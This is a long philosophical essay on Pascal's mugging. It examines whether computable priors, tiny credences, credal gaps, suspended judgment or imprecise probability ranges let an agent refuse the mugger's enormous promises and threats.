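A real-valued prior can give positive probability to only countably many worlds, so an agent has to leave some out. A natural choice is to cover the worlds that a program can generate. There are countably many of these because every program is a finite string of symbols, and a simplicity prior gives each of them positive probability. But no program can compute the standard simplicity prior, and by Putnam's diagonal argument, any prior a program can compute misses some pattern that another program could generate.

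Take the agent who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, with every chance equally likely. Putnam's method builds a sequence against her by choosing heads whenever her credence in heads is 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise:

| Toss | Her credence in heads | Result chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | Tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads |
| 4 | 3/5 | Tails |

The sequence alternates forever, and a very short program can print it. Yet she never gives the next result a credence above 1/2, so her prior probability for the first *n* results is at most 1/2ⁿ. That probability is below 10⁻³⁰ for the first hundred results and zero for the whole sequence.

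She could change her prior to include alternating sequences, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence to which the new prior assigns probability zero. The procedure only computes her credences and compares them with 1/2, so if her prior is computable, the sequence is too. Every computable prior therefore assigns zero to some computable sequence, and violates regularity even for worlds that programs can generate.

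Mixing all the computable priors would avoid the problem in theory. Sterkenburg explains that the mixture would learn the probabilities of every computable source, but no program can compute it because no program can list all the computable priors. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to get around this by using a wider class of priors, which programs can approximate from below. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that a diagonal argument still defeats their approach.

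None of this helps Pascal, because Putnam's argument does not show which computable worlds a prior leaves out. A prior might leave out an obscure sequence of coin tosses and still give positive probability to every promise the mugger could make.

Leaving out uncomputable worlds rules out laws of nature that no program could follow. It still allows chance, since a program can state the probabilities for a fair coin without predicting how it will land. One excluded world would contain a box that correctly answers whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no program can do for all programs. An agent who considers only computable worlds will never believe that the box can do this, however many of its answers she checks, because a program with those answers stored in it would have given them too. Sterkenburg calls the restriction to computable sources an inductive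 assumption.

A simplicity prior gives zero probability to uncomputable laws, even when the evidence has not ruled them out. Anyone who uses one therefore cannot object to giving infinite rewards zero probability on the principle that every possibility must get more than zero. She can defend her own zeros on the ground that she could not calculate predictions from an uncomputable law anyway. That defense does not extend to infinite rewards, because a short program can repeat one happy life forever.

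### Whether people can hold extremely low credences

Pascal can satisfy regularity by giving the mugger's claim a positive credence so low that even an enormous promise is worth little. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger challenges this by getting his victim to admit that he would take the offer seriously if the sky opened. The victim's credence in a claim must be at least his credence that he will see some evidence, multiplied by his credence in the claim given that evidence. If he thinks the sky has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of opening, and would then think the mugger 50% likely to be honest, his present credence in the mugger's honesty must be at least 5 × 10⁻²¹. At that credence, a large enough promise would justify paying.

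This repeats the argument from learning with a specific number. It does not work against someone who, like the Muggle of the story, would still refuse to believe the mugger's figure after seeing the sky open. Yudkowsky finds that refusal absurd, but he replies to the argument differently. If he started with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in a claim and then saw evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, he would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether his prior had been a mistake, rather than settle for 10⁻⁹⁰. He would do this only if he actually saw the evidence, and imagining it does not oblige him to raise his credence now.

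Yudkowsky admits that this is incoherent, but thinks it acceptable for people with limited computing power. His example is someone who gives a theorem a 50 percent probability because she cannot tell whether it follows from her axioms. She then sees a lemma that makes the proof obvious and becomes 90 percent sure that the lemma and the theorem are both true. She has discovered what her axioms already implied, and her earlier figure was wrong.

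This incoherence can cost Pascal money. Suppose he now gives the mugger a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest if the sky opens, but knows he would raise that to one in two if he saw it open. A bookmaker can pay him one cent for a ticket that pays $100 if the mugger proves honest, with the sale canceled if the sky stays closed. If the sky opens, Pascal will pay up to $50 to buy the ticket back. He then loses nearly $50, and he gains nothing if the sky stays closed.

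The argument from learning is also much weaker if people may revise their priors in this way, because its second premise is that agents change their credences only by conditioning on evidence. Ben's credence would not have to stay at zero if he could look at the hole in the sky and decide that he should never have started with zero.

The mugger also asks whether anyone with an "error-prone neural brain" could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Nobody could, which may suggest that nobody should be that confident of anything. Yudkowsky replies that human error cannot set a minimum for every credence, because the credences in enough mutually exclusive hypotheses would then add up to more than 1. If the minimum is ε, this happens once there are more than 1/ε such hypotheses.

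For example, suppose nobody may have a credence below one in a trillion. A hundred coin tosses have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible results, so credences of one in a trillion in each would add up to about 1.3 × 10¹⁸, when they should add up to one. Even a very unreliable person must therefore give nearly all of these results far less than one chance in a trillion. She doesn't need to judge each result separately, because judging that the coin is fair gives her a probability for every one. If she predicted of each possible result that it would not come up, she would be wrong exactly once.

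This refutes a general minimum but does not show that the mugger's claim belongs below it, since up to a trillion mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a credence of at least one in a trillion. Pascal's low credences also depend on a single judgment, which could be wrong. If he thinks there is one chance in a million that his argument for a low prior is mistaken, his credence in the mugger's claim should be at least a millionth of what it would be if the argument were mistaken. But he cannot calculate this minimum without knowing that other credence, which he cannot get from his doubts about the argument. Yudkowsky concludes that a hypothesis must meet some condition before such self-doubt should count in its favor, but he does not say what condition.

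## Whether a probability needs a justification before it can be assigned

Yudkowsky's missing condition matters to Pascal because the mugger never shows that his claim deserves a probability. He gets Pascal to admit that the claim is possible, and then asks how probable it is. Pascal could decline to answer if he accepted the further-justification thesis, the thesis that assigning a credence to a possible world requires some justification beyond its being conceivable.

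A world without that justification gets no credence, not even zero. This is a credal gap, like Cara's about the mugger. Ben broke the rule of regularity by giving a possibility zero probability, whereas Cara rejects the rule's assumption that every possibility has a probability.

The thesis that a probability needs further justification before it can be assigned is vague until someone explains what that justification is. It might be evidence for the hypothesis, background facts that permit assigning a probability, the agent's taking the hypothesis seriously as a possibility, or a testable theory or data.

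### Four things that could justify a credence

The simplest proposal is an evidentialist one from the online debate about Pascal's mugging. It separates a hypothesis's plausibility, which is its prior, from its probability, which combines that prior with evidence. A hypothesis that has only plausibility then contributes nothing to expected utility.

This proposal has trouble with a fair coin. Before the toss, nobody has evidence for heads beyond its prior plausibility, yet a credence of 1/2 is plainly reasonable. The proposal also allows the worlds from de Blanc's theorem. Each of them predicted everything the agent has seen, so her evidence has raised its probability along with that of the ordinary world. Finally, the mugger's argument works again with very little evidence. If his word makes his claim even 1 percent more probable, Pascal has to count it at its full credence of about 10⁻¹⁶,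 which was enough to make him hand over his wallet.

Our knowledge of how coins behave justifies the 1/2. The philosopher of science John Norton generalizes this in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*. He thinks the facts of a subject determine how we may reason about it, so we may use probabilities only where background facts license them, as when a physical theory supplies the chances. Without such facts, we can use the probability calculus to draw strong conclusions from almost nothing. One of his examples is Peter van Inwagen's answer to why anything exists. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread our credence roughly evenly over the worlds, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy, because no background fact justifies any probabilities over these worlds.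 He makes a similar complaint about the doomsday argument, and it would also apply to Hanson's leverage penalty, since no known process picked you at random from all agents.

Norton starts from a puzzle of the economist John Maynard Keynes to show what an agent could have in place of a probability. You know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. You have no reason to favor any of the three, so you give France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, and you have no reason to favor either France or the British Isles, so you also give France 1/2.

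Often there is no finest division of the possibilities over which to spread your credence evenly. Suppose a glass contains between half and twice as much wine as water. The probability that there is more water than wine is 1/3 if you spread your credence evenly over the ratio of wine to water, but 2/3 if you spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, and neither ratio is more basic.

Norton concludes that in complete ignorance, every claim that could be true or false has the same degree of support, which he calls *I*. "More water than wine" and its negation both have support *I*. *I* does not behave like a probability, because the support for a claim and the support for its negation do not add up to 1. If Pascal were completely ignorant about the mugger's powers, "he will deliver one day" and "he will deliver 10¹⁸ days" would both have support *I*, and Pascal could not multiply *I*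 by a number of days.

Keynes thought that many probabilities have no numerical value. He held that we can find a number only when we can divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. In a review, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) mocked this view by comparing Keynes to a surveyor who comes to a mountain hidden in mist and gives it a "non-numerical height". The joke depends on the assumption that a probability, like a mountain's height, exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Someone who accepts the further-justification thesis denies that this is true of the probability of the mugger's claim.

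In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi 2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi calls a hypothesis seriously possible for an agent if it is consistent with her full beliefs. Pascal can conceive of a man with magical powers, but if he fully believes that no such people exist, the mugger's honesty is not a serious possibility for him. This fits Charles Peirce's earlier view that a settled belief needs no defense until something, usually a surprise, gives a positive reason to doubt it. The mugger's question does not give Pascal such a reason to doubt his belief that no one has magical powers.

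Strictly speaking, Levi's agent assigns a probability of 0 here rather than no probability. Whatever follows from her full beliefs has a probability of 1, so whatever they exclude has a probability of 0. Unlike Ben, she can change this zero, because she can give up a full belief for a good reason. She then needs credences in the possibilities she no longer excludes. Levi thinks her evidence alone cannot supply them, and that she also needs a "confirmational commitment", a rule for what her credences should be given each set of full beliefs she might have. She may revise this rule too.

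Full belief seems to commit people to reckless bets. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 1 should stake her life on it to win a penny. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, Del Rio (2022) raises this objection to the related view that belief is a credence of 1, since he can believe that it is 5:26 p.m. without being willing to bet his life on it. One reply is that people no longer treat a belief as settled when the stakes are high enough. This would not help Pascal, because the mugger can raise the stakes as far as he likes.

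Vaden Masrani asks for data. He is a critic of longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in our decisions. Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, argues that a probability with no measurements behind it claims knowledge we do not have. He relies on an argument of Karl Popper's:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict today what we will only learn tomorrow.
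3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Masrani also applies this to probabilistic forecasts, such as one that gives a 10 percent chance of artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe. He exempts conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen."

In a later post, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani treats probabilities as assumptions that we choose because they are useful. We give each face of a die 1/6, but we might choose other numbers if the die were dropped in sand. Anyone who makes such an assumption has to defend it with data or with a physical theory, such as statistical mechanics. Pascal has neither for beings outside our simulation. (Masrani would give physically impossible events a probability of zero, so if the mugger's powers broke the laws of physics, he would not leave a gap either.)

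### From having no credence to keeping the wallet

Pascal might use the thesis to argue for refusing the mugger as follows:

1. He may have a credence in a claim only if something beyond its being conceivable justifies one.
2. Nothing of the right kind justifies a credence in the mugger's claim.
3. So he should have no credence in it.
4. A possible reward adds to the expected utility of an act only through its probability.
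5. So the promised reward adds nothing to the expected utility of paying.
6. Paying costs him his wallet, so he should refuse.

The argument goes wrong at the fifth step. If one term in a sum has no value, the sum has no total, and Pascal cannot produce a total by treating the missing term as zero. He needs a separate rule for making decisions when some outcomes have no assigned probability.

Several rules are available, and they disagree. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day. In one version, the mugger promises Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days if he pays. In another, the mugger threatens Pascal with 10¹⁸ days of misery if he refuses, and would certainly spare him if he paid.

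| Rule | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out outcomes that have no credence, and maximize expected utility over the rest | Keep the wallet | Keep the wallet |
| Choose the act with the better worst outcome | Keep the wallet | Pay |
| Choose the act with the better best outcome | Pay | Keep the wallet |
| Choose an act only if it does at least as well whether or not the mugger is honest | No answer | No answer |

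Only the rule of leaving the outcomes out protects Pascal in both versions. The thesis gives no reason to prefer that rule, because it concerns which credences he may have. A cautious person could agree that she isn't entitled to assign a probability and still pay the threatening mugger. To defend leaving the outcomes out, Pascal needs a reason to ignore a world that doesn't depend on its probability.

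Without such a rule, credal gaps would spoil ordinary decisions too. Masrani quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan on someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she has any positive credence that the Pasadena game will follow either meal, the expected utility of ordering that meal is undefined. Masrani takes this as a reason to deny that we must have a credence in everything. But if the diner thinks the game might follow a meal and has no credence, not even zero, that it will, the meal's expected utility is still undefined unless she may leave the game out of the calculation.

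Leaving worlds out also changes what the remaining credences mean. A credence in a claim and a credence in its negation must add up to 1, so Pascal cannot be exactly 99.9 percent confident that the mugger is lying and have no credence that he is honest. But he can have credences on the supposition that the actual world is one of those that have earned a credence. On that supposition, he might think it 95 percent likely that the mugger will disappear with the wallet and 5 percent likely that he will laugh and give it back. (If experience justifies only a confidence of *at least* 99.9 percent that the mugger is lying, Pascal has a range of probabilities and not a complete gap.)

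### How a gap differs from a zero

If Pascal leaves a possible world out, he will pay nothing to guard against it, however terrible it would be, just as if he had given it a credence of zero. One of Masrani's correspondents made a similar complaint about relying only on the best explanation of the evidence. If the second-best explanation implies that we are in serious danger, ignoring it seems reckless. Masrani replied that taking a weighted average of explanations does not produce a better one, since nobody could improve physics by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity.

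But expected utility averages the values of outcomes, not the theories that predict them. A doctor who thinks her patient probably has flu, but might have meningitis, can treat him for both without believing he has a mixture of the two.

New evidence can affect a missing credence differently from a credence of zero. The twenty correctly called coin tosses left Ben at zero and Cara without a credence, so it may seem that she, like Ben, could never learn anything about the mugger. In *Pure Induction*, Keynes (1920) argues more generally that repeated observations can strengthen a generalization only if we already have some probability for it "from some other source".

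Cara could still acquire a credence without using Bayes' theorem, by reasoning from the new fact of the twenty calls. She may know how often conjurers manage such things, and she can now form credences about whether she saw a trick, a run of luck or an unknown power. Levi's agent does something similar when she gives up the belief that ruled out the powers.

It is hard to say which number Cara should choose. Suppose she settles on 10⁻¹⁰. The tosses had a likelihood ratio of about a million, so an agent who started at 10⁻¹⁶ would have reached the same figure, and a critic will say that 10⁻¹⁶ was Cara's credence from the start. She can reply that 10⁻¹⁶ played no part in her earlier choices and that she could just as well have settled on a figure other than 10⁻¹⁰. This answers the critic but makes her new credence look arbitrary.

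Her gap also depends on her not planning too far ahead. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that the mugger will call all twenty tosses correctly, and she plans to adopt a credence of 1 in 1,000 in his claim if he does and zero if he fails. Together these imply a present credence of one in a billion. To keep the gap, she must leave some possible observations without a credence, or have no settled view about how she would respond to them.

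Once a world is justified, its rewards count fully in Pascal's expected value calculation. If the mugger does enough to justify a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, he can promise 10¹⁸ days, and Pascal faces the original problem again. The thesis therefore protects him only from claims with no justification. Among the worlds with a justified credence, his prior must still fall fast enough as the rewards grow.

### Whether choices reveal a credence

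A more basic objection is that nobody can have a credal gap. Masrani's correspondent argued that we can only make decisions by using our credences. Whether he takes an umbrella, for example, depends on how likely he thinks rain is. If credences guide us anyway, he argued, we should try to make them as accurate as we can.

Masrani answers with the example of choosing between tea and coffee. To maximize expected utility, you would need to list your options and their consequences, decide how much you value each, and write down numbers such as the probability that you will burn your mouth if you drink tea. Each step involves further decisions, and making all of those by maximizing expected utility would lead to an infinite regress. He is right that people rarely choose a drink this way, but on Savage's account they have credences if their choices fit a pattern, even if they never think of a number.

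If Pascal assigns no probability to the mugger's claim, he refuses every promise that costs him his wallet and accepts every promise that is free. If he values each happy day equally, no positive credence fits these choices, because at a credence of *c*, any promise of more than 1/*c* days would be worth the wallet. A credence of zero fits them if he breaks ties in favor of possible gains. His choices therefore do not reveal a small credence that he has failed to notice, but an observer could not tell from them whether he assigns the claim a probability of zero or none at all.

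Masrani's *A response to the EA forum* quotes a critic who argues that an agent must have probabilities for empirical hypotheses because she could otherwise accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Norton describes a Dutch book against someone who is completely ignorant about which one of three possibilities is true. She thinks each possibility is as well supported as its negation, so an even bet on each seems fair to her. If she bets 1 unit on each, she wins one bet and loses two, so she loses 1 unit overall whichever possibility is true.

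Norton replies that Cara should turn the bets down. The argument assumes that for every claim, there is some price at which she would take either side of a bet, but someone with no credence in a claim need not have such a price. Cara accepts only bets on which she cannot lose, so nobody can turn them into a certain loss. Norton also mentions Hájek's joke about a "Czech book", in which a benevolent bookmaker uses an agent's incoherent odds to guarantee her a profit.

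He adds that if we assume an agent has fair prices, we have already assumed that those prices obey the rules of probability. An agent who makes the same kind of bet many times will do equally well on either side only if her price matches how often the claims turn out to be true. These frequencies obey the rules of probability, so her fair prices must too.

Savage's theorem relies on the postulate that a person can rank any two acts. Anyone who satisfies this and his other postulates chooses as if she had a probability for every event. But Cara cannot rank paying against refusing, and the question is whether that makes her irrational.

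A defender of the postulate could argue that her indecision could lose her money. Suppose she has no preference between her wallet and the mugger's promise, or between the promise and her wallet minus one coin. She might trade the wallet for the promise, then the promise for the lighter wallet, and lose a coin for nothing. However, she can avoid this by remembering what she started with. Norton quotes Patrick Maher's similar reply to an argument against people who prefer apple pie to cherry, cherry to apricot and apricot to apple. The argument assumes that they make each trade without thinking about the next.

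Norton believes that every proof of this kind must fail, because the premises of a valid argument are always at least as strong as its conclusion. But a valid argument can still be persuasive if its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion. Norton answers that his objection applies only to proofs of contingent claims, meaning claims that could have been false. A supporter of Savage may deny that the requirements of rationality are contingent. The theorem gives someone who is confident that she could rank any two acts a good reason to think she has probabilities for everything, but it doesn't give Cara such a reason.

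### Credences that the thesis might take away

Masrani's critics objected that, by his reasoning, nobody could assign a probability to the roll of a die or to the number of guests at tomorrow's Christmas party. These are not very strong counterexamples, because we know a good deal about dice and parties.

Untested physical theories are a harder case for the view that only data can justify a credence. Suppose a detector that could test a new theory would cost $10 million, and discovering that the theory is true would be worth $2 billion. By expected value, the detector is worth building if the theory's probability is above 0.5 percent. On this view, though, the theory has no credence before its first test. A physicist who leaves every hypothesis without a credence out of her calculations will never build the detector, so she will never collect the data that could justify one.

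Requiring only that a theory be testable would not rule out the claim made by Bostrom's mugger. He says he will come back the next day, so Pascal can easily test the claim by handing over the wallet and waiting.

Norton's approach offers a better answer, because the relevant background facts don't have to be about this particular theory. If 3 of the last 100 proposals of the same type survived their first tests, that record might justify a credence of about 3 percent. No such record exists for promises from outside our simulation. Physicists would still have to agree on which earlier proposals were of the same type, as Karnofsky's donors had to for charities. A novel theory may also resemble none of them.

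Forecasts about the far future raise a similar problem. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani reports the researcher Max Daniel's objection that astronomy and climatology already make some predictions over very long periods. A commenter on *A Sequence Against Strong Longtermism*, where Masrani collected his replies, says that the case for longtermism also rests on tested physics, and would find that case weak if physicists had shown that the universe would end in 1,000 years.

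Another comment on the post disputes the inference that outcomes are unpredictable because ideas are. Someone may think there is a 10 percent chance that she will quit her job after further reflection. She does not know what she will think of, but she can still estimate her earnings. If she will earn $50,000 by staying and nothing by quitting, she should expect $45,000.

This is a good reply to Popper's argument as Masrani uses it, because it shows that we can have a probability for what people will do without knowing what they will think. It does not show that we have a probability for what humanity will do in a million years. The employee knows herself and has seen other people leave their jobs, but nobody has seen a civilization last that long.

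The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* faces both kinds of question. Her colleague's equations fit all the data on dark energy, so none of the four conditions seems to prevent her from having a credence in them. According to the equations, a googolplex people could one day exist. Masrani could still object to assigning any probability to the claim that our descendants will use dark energy to support that many people. But if even a tiny probability is justified, the stakes will dominate her decisions, even though no mugger is involved.

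### Suspending judgment

The philosopher Jane Friedman's work on agnosticism bears on whether someone with no evidence should suspend judgment or assign a probability. In 2013, she argued that suspending judgment about a claim is not just having a middling credence in it. She starts from the principle that you may suspend judgment about an ordinary claim when you have no evidence for or against it.

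Suppose you have no evidence about fourteen unrelated claims and give each a credence of 1/2. Your credence must then be 1 in 16,384 that all of them are true and about 99.994 percent that at least one is. You have no evidence about these combined claims either, so you may suspend judgment about them too. With more unrelated claims, these two credences get as close to 0 and 1 as we like. Suspending judgment would therefore have to be compatible with every credence strictly between 0 and 1, not only with middling ones.

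Friedman argues that even this is too narrow. An agent without any evidence must give zero credence to some of a table's uncountably many possible lengths. Yet by Friedman's principle, the agent may suspend judgment about each of them. If so, suspending judgment is compatible with a credence of zero, so it cannot be the same as having a credence between 0 and 1.

Del Rio replies to this part of the argument by distinguishing two ways of lacking evidence. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. Philo has found a ticket and does not know whether it even belongs to a lottery. Friedman's principle is plausible for Philo. But only someone in Sophie's position has to give some possibilities a credence of zero, and she knows too much about her lottery for the principle to be obvious in her case.

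Pascal is more like Philo, since he has no idea what range of powers a magician might have. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, the blogger theviolethour describes a similar position in poker. A player who knows the game and the deck can usefully assign probabilities to the other players' hands. Someone who has never heard of card games could make up probabilities too, but would do better to find out what is going on first.

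However, being entitled to suspend judgment about a claim does not mean having no credence in it. Friedman's argument about the fourteen claims uses the agent's credences in them, so it cannot show that she has none. Brössel and Eder, in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, point out that a typical three-year-old has no attitude toward general relativity and is not suspending judgment about it. They think that we have no credence in claims we have never considered, but that once we consider a claim, we can both have a credence in it and suspend judgment about it.

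Brössel and Eder's case for this relies on del Rio's example of an urn that holds an unknown number of marbles, at least one, each red or blue. You may suspend judgment about whether all the marbles are blue and about whether some are, yet you would rather bet on "some". Brössel and Eder want an account of suspension that allows for this difference in confidence. But the preference alone does not prove that you have credences. A bet on "some" wins whenever a bet on "all" does, and may win when it does not, so you can prefer it without assigning a probability to either. Similarly, if two bets paid the same prize, Pascal would rather bet that the mugger can deliver at least a thousand days than that he can deliver at least a million, because anyone who can deliver a million can deliver a thousand. Pascal may still have no way to compare either bet with keeping his wallet.

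Brössel and Eder themselves propose that an agent has several strategies for reasoning from her evidence and trusts each to some degree. Her credence in a claim is the average of the credences these strategies recommend, weighted by her trust in each. Whether she suspends judgment also depends on her attitude to those credences. Suppose Pascal trusts two strategies equally, and they recommend credences of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ in the mugger's claim. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days has an expected value of about 50 million happy days. Pascal may suspend judgment about whether the mugger is honest, but he should still hand over his wallet if he maximizes expected utility.

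## Using a range of probabilities in place of one number

Brössel and Eder's Pascal hands over his wallet because he averages 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ into a single credence. If he has no good reason for any particular weighting of the two strategies, he could keep both figures. His credence is then imprecise, meaning that a set of probability functions represents his opinions instead of a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. Pascal is more confident of rain than of snow only if every member is, and where the members disagree, he has no settled view. People often summarize the set as a range, here from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. Unlike Cara, who has no credence in the mugger's claim at all, this Pascal can still say that the claim is less likely than thirty heads in a row.

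The usual argument for ranges is that thin evidence does not support a precise number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, illustrates this argument before opposing it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics about such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, so 54 percent seems no better than 18 or 91 as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a precise credence would be a mistake here even for someone with unlimited computing power, because the evidence itself is unspecific.

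Vallinder adapts an example with urns in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. One urn holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, and another holds a hundred that are black or white in an unknown ratio. Someone who uses single probabilities might assign 1/2 to drawing a black marble from either urn, although she knows much more about the first. If she uses ranges, she can assign 1/2 for the first urn and a wide range for the second.

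### The mugger's offer under a range

Suppose Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver ranges from 0 to ε. The mugger promises *N* happy days in exchange for money worth *c* days. If a probability function in Pascal's set assigns probability *p* to the mugger delivering, the expected gain from paying is *pN* − *c*. Across the set, the expected gain therefore ranges from −*c* to ε*N* − *c*, which is close to ε*N* when the reward is large. The table uses Bostrom's figures, with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, *N* = 10¹⁸ and *c* = 1, and assumes that a threatening mugger would certainly spare Pascal if he paid.

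| | Promise of 10¹⁸ happy days | Threat of 10¹⁸ days of misery |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from paying | −1 to 99 | −1 |
| Expected gain from refusing | 0 | −100 to 0 |

Under a rule called maximality, an act is wrong only if some other act has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. In both columns, paying has the higher expected utility under some functions and refusing has it under others, so Pascal may do either.

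A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the act whose lowest expectation is highest. Under this rule, Pascal refuses the promise, because 0 is better than −1, but gives in to the threat, because −1 is better than −100. He can resist a smaller threat, such as 10¹⁵ days of misery, because the lowest expectation of refusing would be only −0.1. But a mugger who knows ε can always name a threat large enough to work, so the rule protects Pascal only from muggers who make promises.

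If the range excludes zero and runs from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, nothing important changes for a promise of 10¹⁸ days. But if the mugger promises 10³¹ days, then even at the lowest probability in the range, paying has an expected gain of 9 days, so both rules require Pascal to pay.

But a set of probabilities can exclude zero without having a positive minimum. Suppose the set contains a function for each whole number *k* from 16 upward, and function *k* gives a probability of 10⁻ᵏ to the mugger's keeping his promise, whatever its size. On its own, any one of these functions would require Pascal to pay for a large enough promise. But a promise of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of only a tenth of a day under function 19, and a promise of 10⁵⁰ days has the same expected value under function 51. Maximality therefore always lets Pascal refuse. An agent with a single prior can refuse every promise only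 if her credence falls about as fast as the promises grow, but here the probability given by each function stays the same however large the promise is.

This works only for promises of a definite size. As with a single prior, Pascal can refuse a St. Petersburg game with prizes in happy days only if some function in his set gives the game zero probability.

### Ranges that include zero

*Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager* (Hájek 2000) makes a similar point about the original wager. Most people who doubt God's existence are not certain enough to give it a credence of exactly zero, but some may have a credence that ranges from zero up to some positive number. Wagering for God has infinite expected utility at every positive probability in this range, but at zero it is worth only the finite value of a religious life in a world without God. If a secular life would be better in such a world, not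 wagering has the higher expected utility at zero, so rationality does not require the doubter to wager. Hájek compares the set of probability functions that represents one person's credence to a group of people with precise credences. Pascal's argument never applied to strict atheists, who give God a probability of zero, and it fails in the same way for someone whose set includes a strict atheist's function.

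In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva tests five decision rules on this case. If the range of probabilities has a positive minimum, all five require wagering. If the range includes zero, only the rule that compares the highest expectations requires wagering regardless of the finite values.

It therefore matters whether a reasonable person's range can include zero. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, calls such a range dogmatic. A probability function that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, so the range will always include zero. Duncan is not a believer, but says that a booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky, would change his mind. Neiva adds that if evidence narrowed such a range to a single number, that number would have to be zero.

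In *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2018) argues that no rational range for a contingent claim includes zero. According to Neiva, she requires every probability function in the set to give a contingent claim more probability than a contradiction. This applies regularity to each function, so the dart that lands on a single point is as much a problem for her requirement as for the original rule. Hájek and Jackson mention that letting the range start at an infinitesimal would also satisfy regularity. Many philosophers think that if God exists, he exists necessarily, in which case Rinard's argument doesn't apply to the wager. It does apply to the mugger, whose honesty is plainly contingent. But a range with no positive minimum satisfies her requirement and still lets Pascal refuse any finite promise.

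Duncan also disputes how Hájek chooses between acts. He treats the differences within the set as a second kind of uncertainty and applies the usual rules for uncertainty to the expectations. A person who wants to minimize her greatest possible regret should wager, because she might otherwise forgo an infinite expectation. Maximin can favor not wagering, but not if God might send unbelievers to an infinitely bad hell. If the punishment is finite but a thousand times as bad as believing mistakenly, maximin permits not wagering only if the highest probability in the range is at most 1/1,000. The threatening mugger exploits maximin in the same way.

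### Whether an agent with a wide range can learn

If thin evidence calls for a wide range, having no evidence seems to call for the widest, from 0 to 1. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that nobody who starts with that range could learn. In one example, you know that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one tenth are, and your credence that all are green ranges from 0 to 1. You draw a green marble and put it back. Ordinary updating multiplies by ten the odds that each probability function in your set gives to all the marbles being green.

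After twenty green marbles, a function that started with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ that all the marbles are green has reached about 1/2. A function that started at 10⁻⁴⁰ has reached only 10⁻²⁰, and for any number strictly between 0 and 1, some function started at the value that twenty green marbles raise to that number. Your range is therefore still 0 to 1, with or without the endpoints. It would be the same after four billion green marbles, when you should at least think it more likely that all are green than that one tenth are.

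Her other argument, which does not involve learning, compares two urns. The first contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the colors in the second. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so no function in your set may give green a probability of 1 for the second. If the first urn instead holds a million marbles, all but one of them green, every function must give green a probability below 999,999 in a million for the second.

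Similar comparisons could set a minimum probability above zero for the mugger's claim. Suppose Pascal is definitely more confident that the mugger is telling the truth than that a fair coin would land heads a billion times in a row. Every probability function in his set must then give the mugger's claim a probability greater than 2 to the power −1,000,000,000, and a promise of 3↑↑↑3 days obliges him to pay. Pascal can avoid this by saying that he has no settled view about which is more likely. That is plausible for such remote possibilities, but much less plausible for Rinard's urns.

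Joyce accepts that some people cannot learn. In a passage that Vallinder quotes, Joyce argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no view about how tosses should change her mind. The statistician Peter Walley likewise regarded the widest range as a trivial model of complete ignorance, and recommended starting from a slightly narrower one.

But narrowing the range may not be enough. Vallinder proves that the final range can still include the whole initial range even if every function's initial credence in heads must lie within some narrower range, such as 10 to 90 percent, and no function may rule out any interval of possible biases. The set contains functions that respond to evidence as slowly as the gambler who began as if he had already seen a billion tosses. However many tosses you see, some function's credence will have hardly changed.

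Limiting the weight each function gives its initial opinion works better. Suppose each function treats its initial opinion about the coin as equivalent to ten earlier tosses, with any proportion of heads. Credences in heads then start anywhere between 0 and 1. After 500 heads and 500 tails, they all lie between 500/1,010 and 510/1,010, or about 49.5 and 50.5 percent. So a very wide initial range does not always prevent learning. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that the problem does not arise for a large class of imprecise credences.

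Anyone who leaves out the stubborn functions still has to justify doing so. Vallinder objects to those who, like Joyce, adopt ranges to avoid going beyond their evidence. Before they have any evidence, they must include almost every function, so their credences in nearly all contingent claims are as wide as possible, and many never narrow. They can avoid this by choosing a smaller set, but that choice also goes beyond the evidence, much as a precise prior does.

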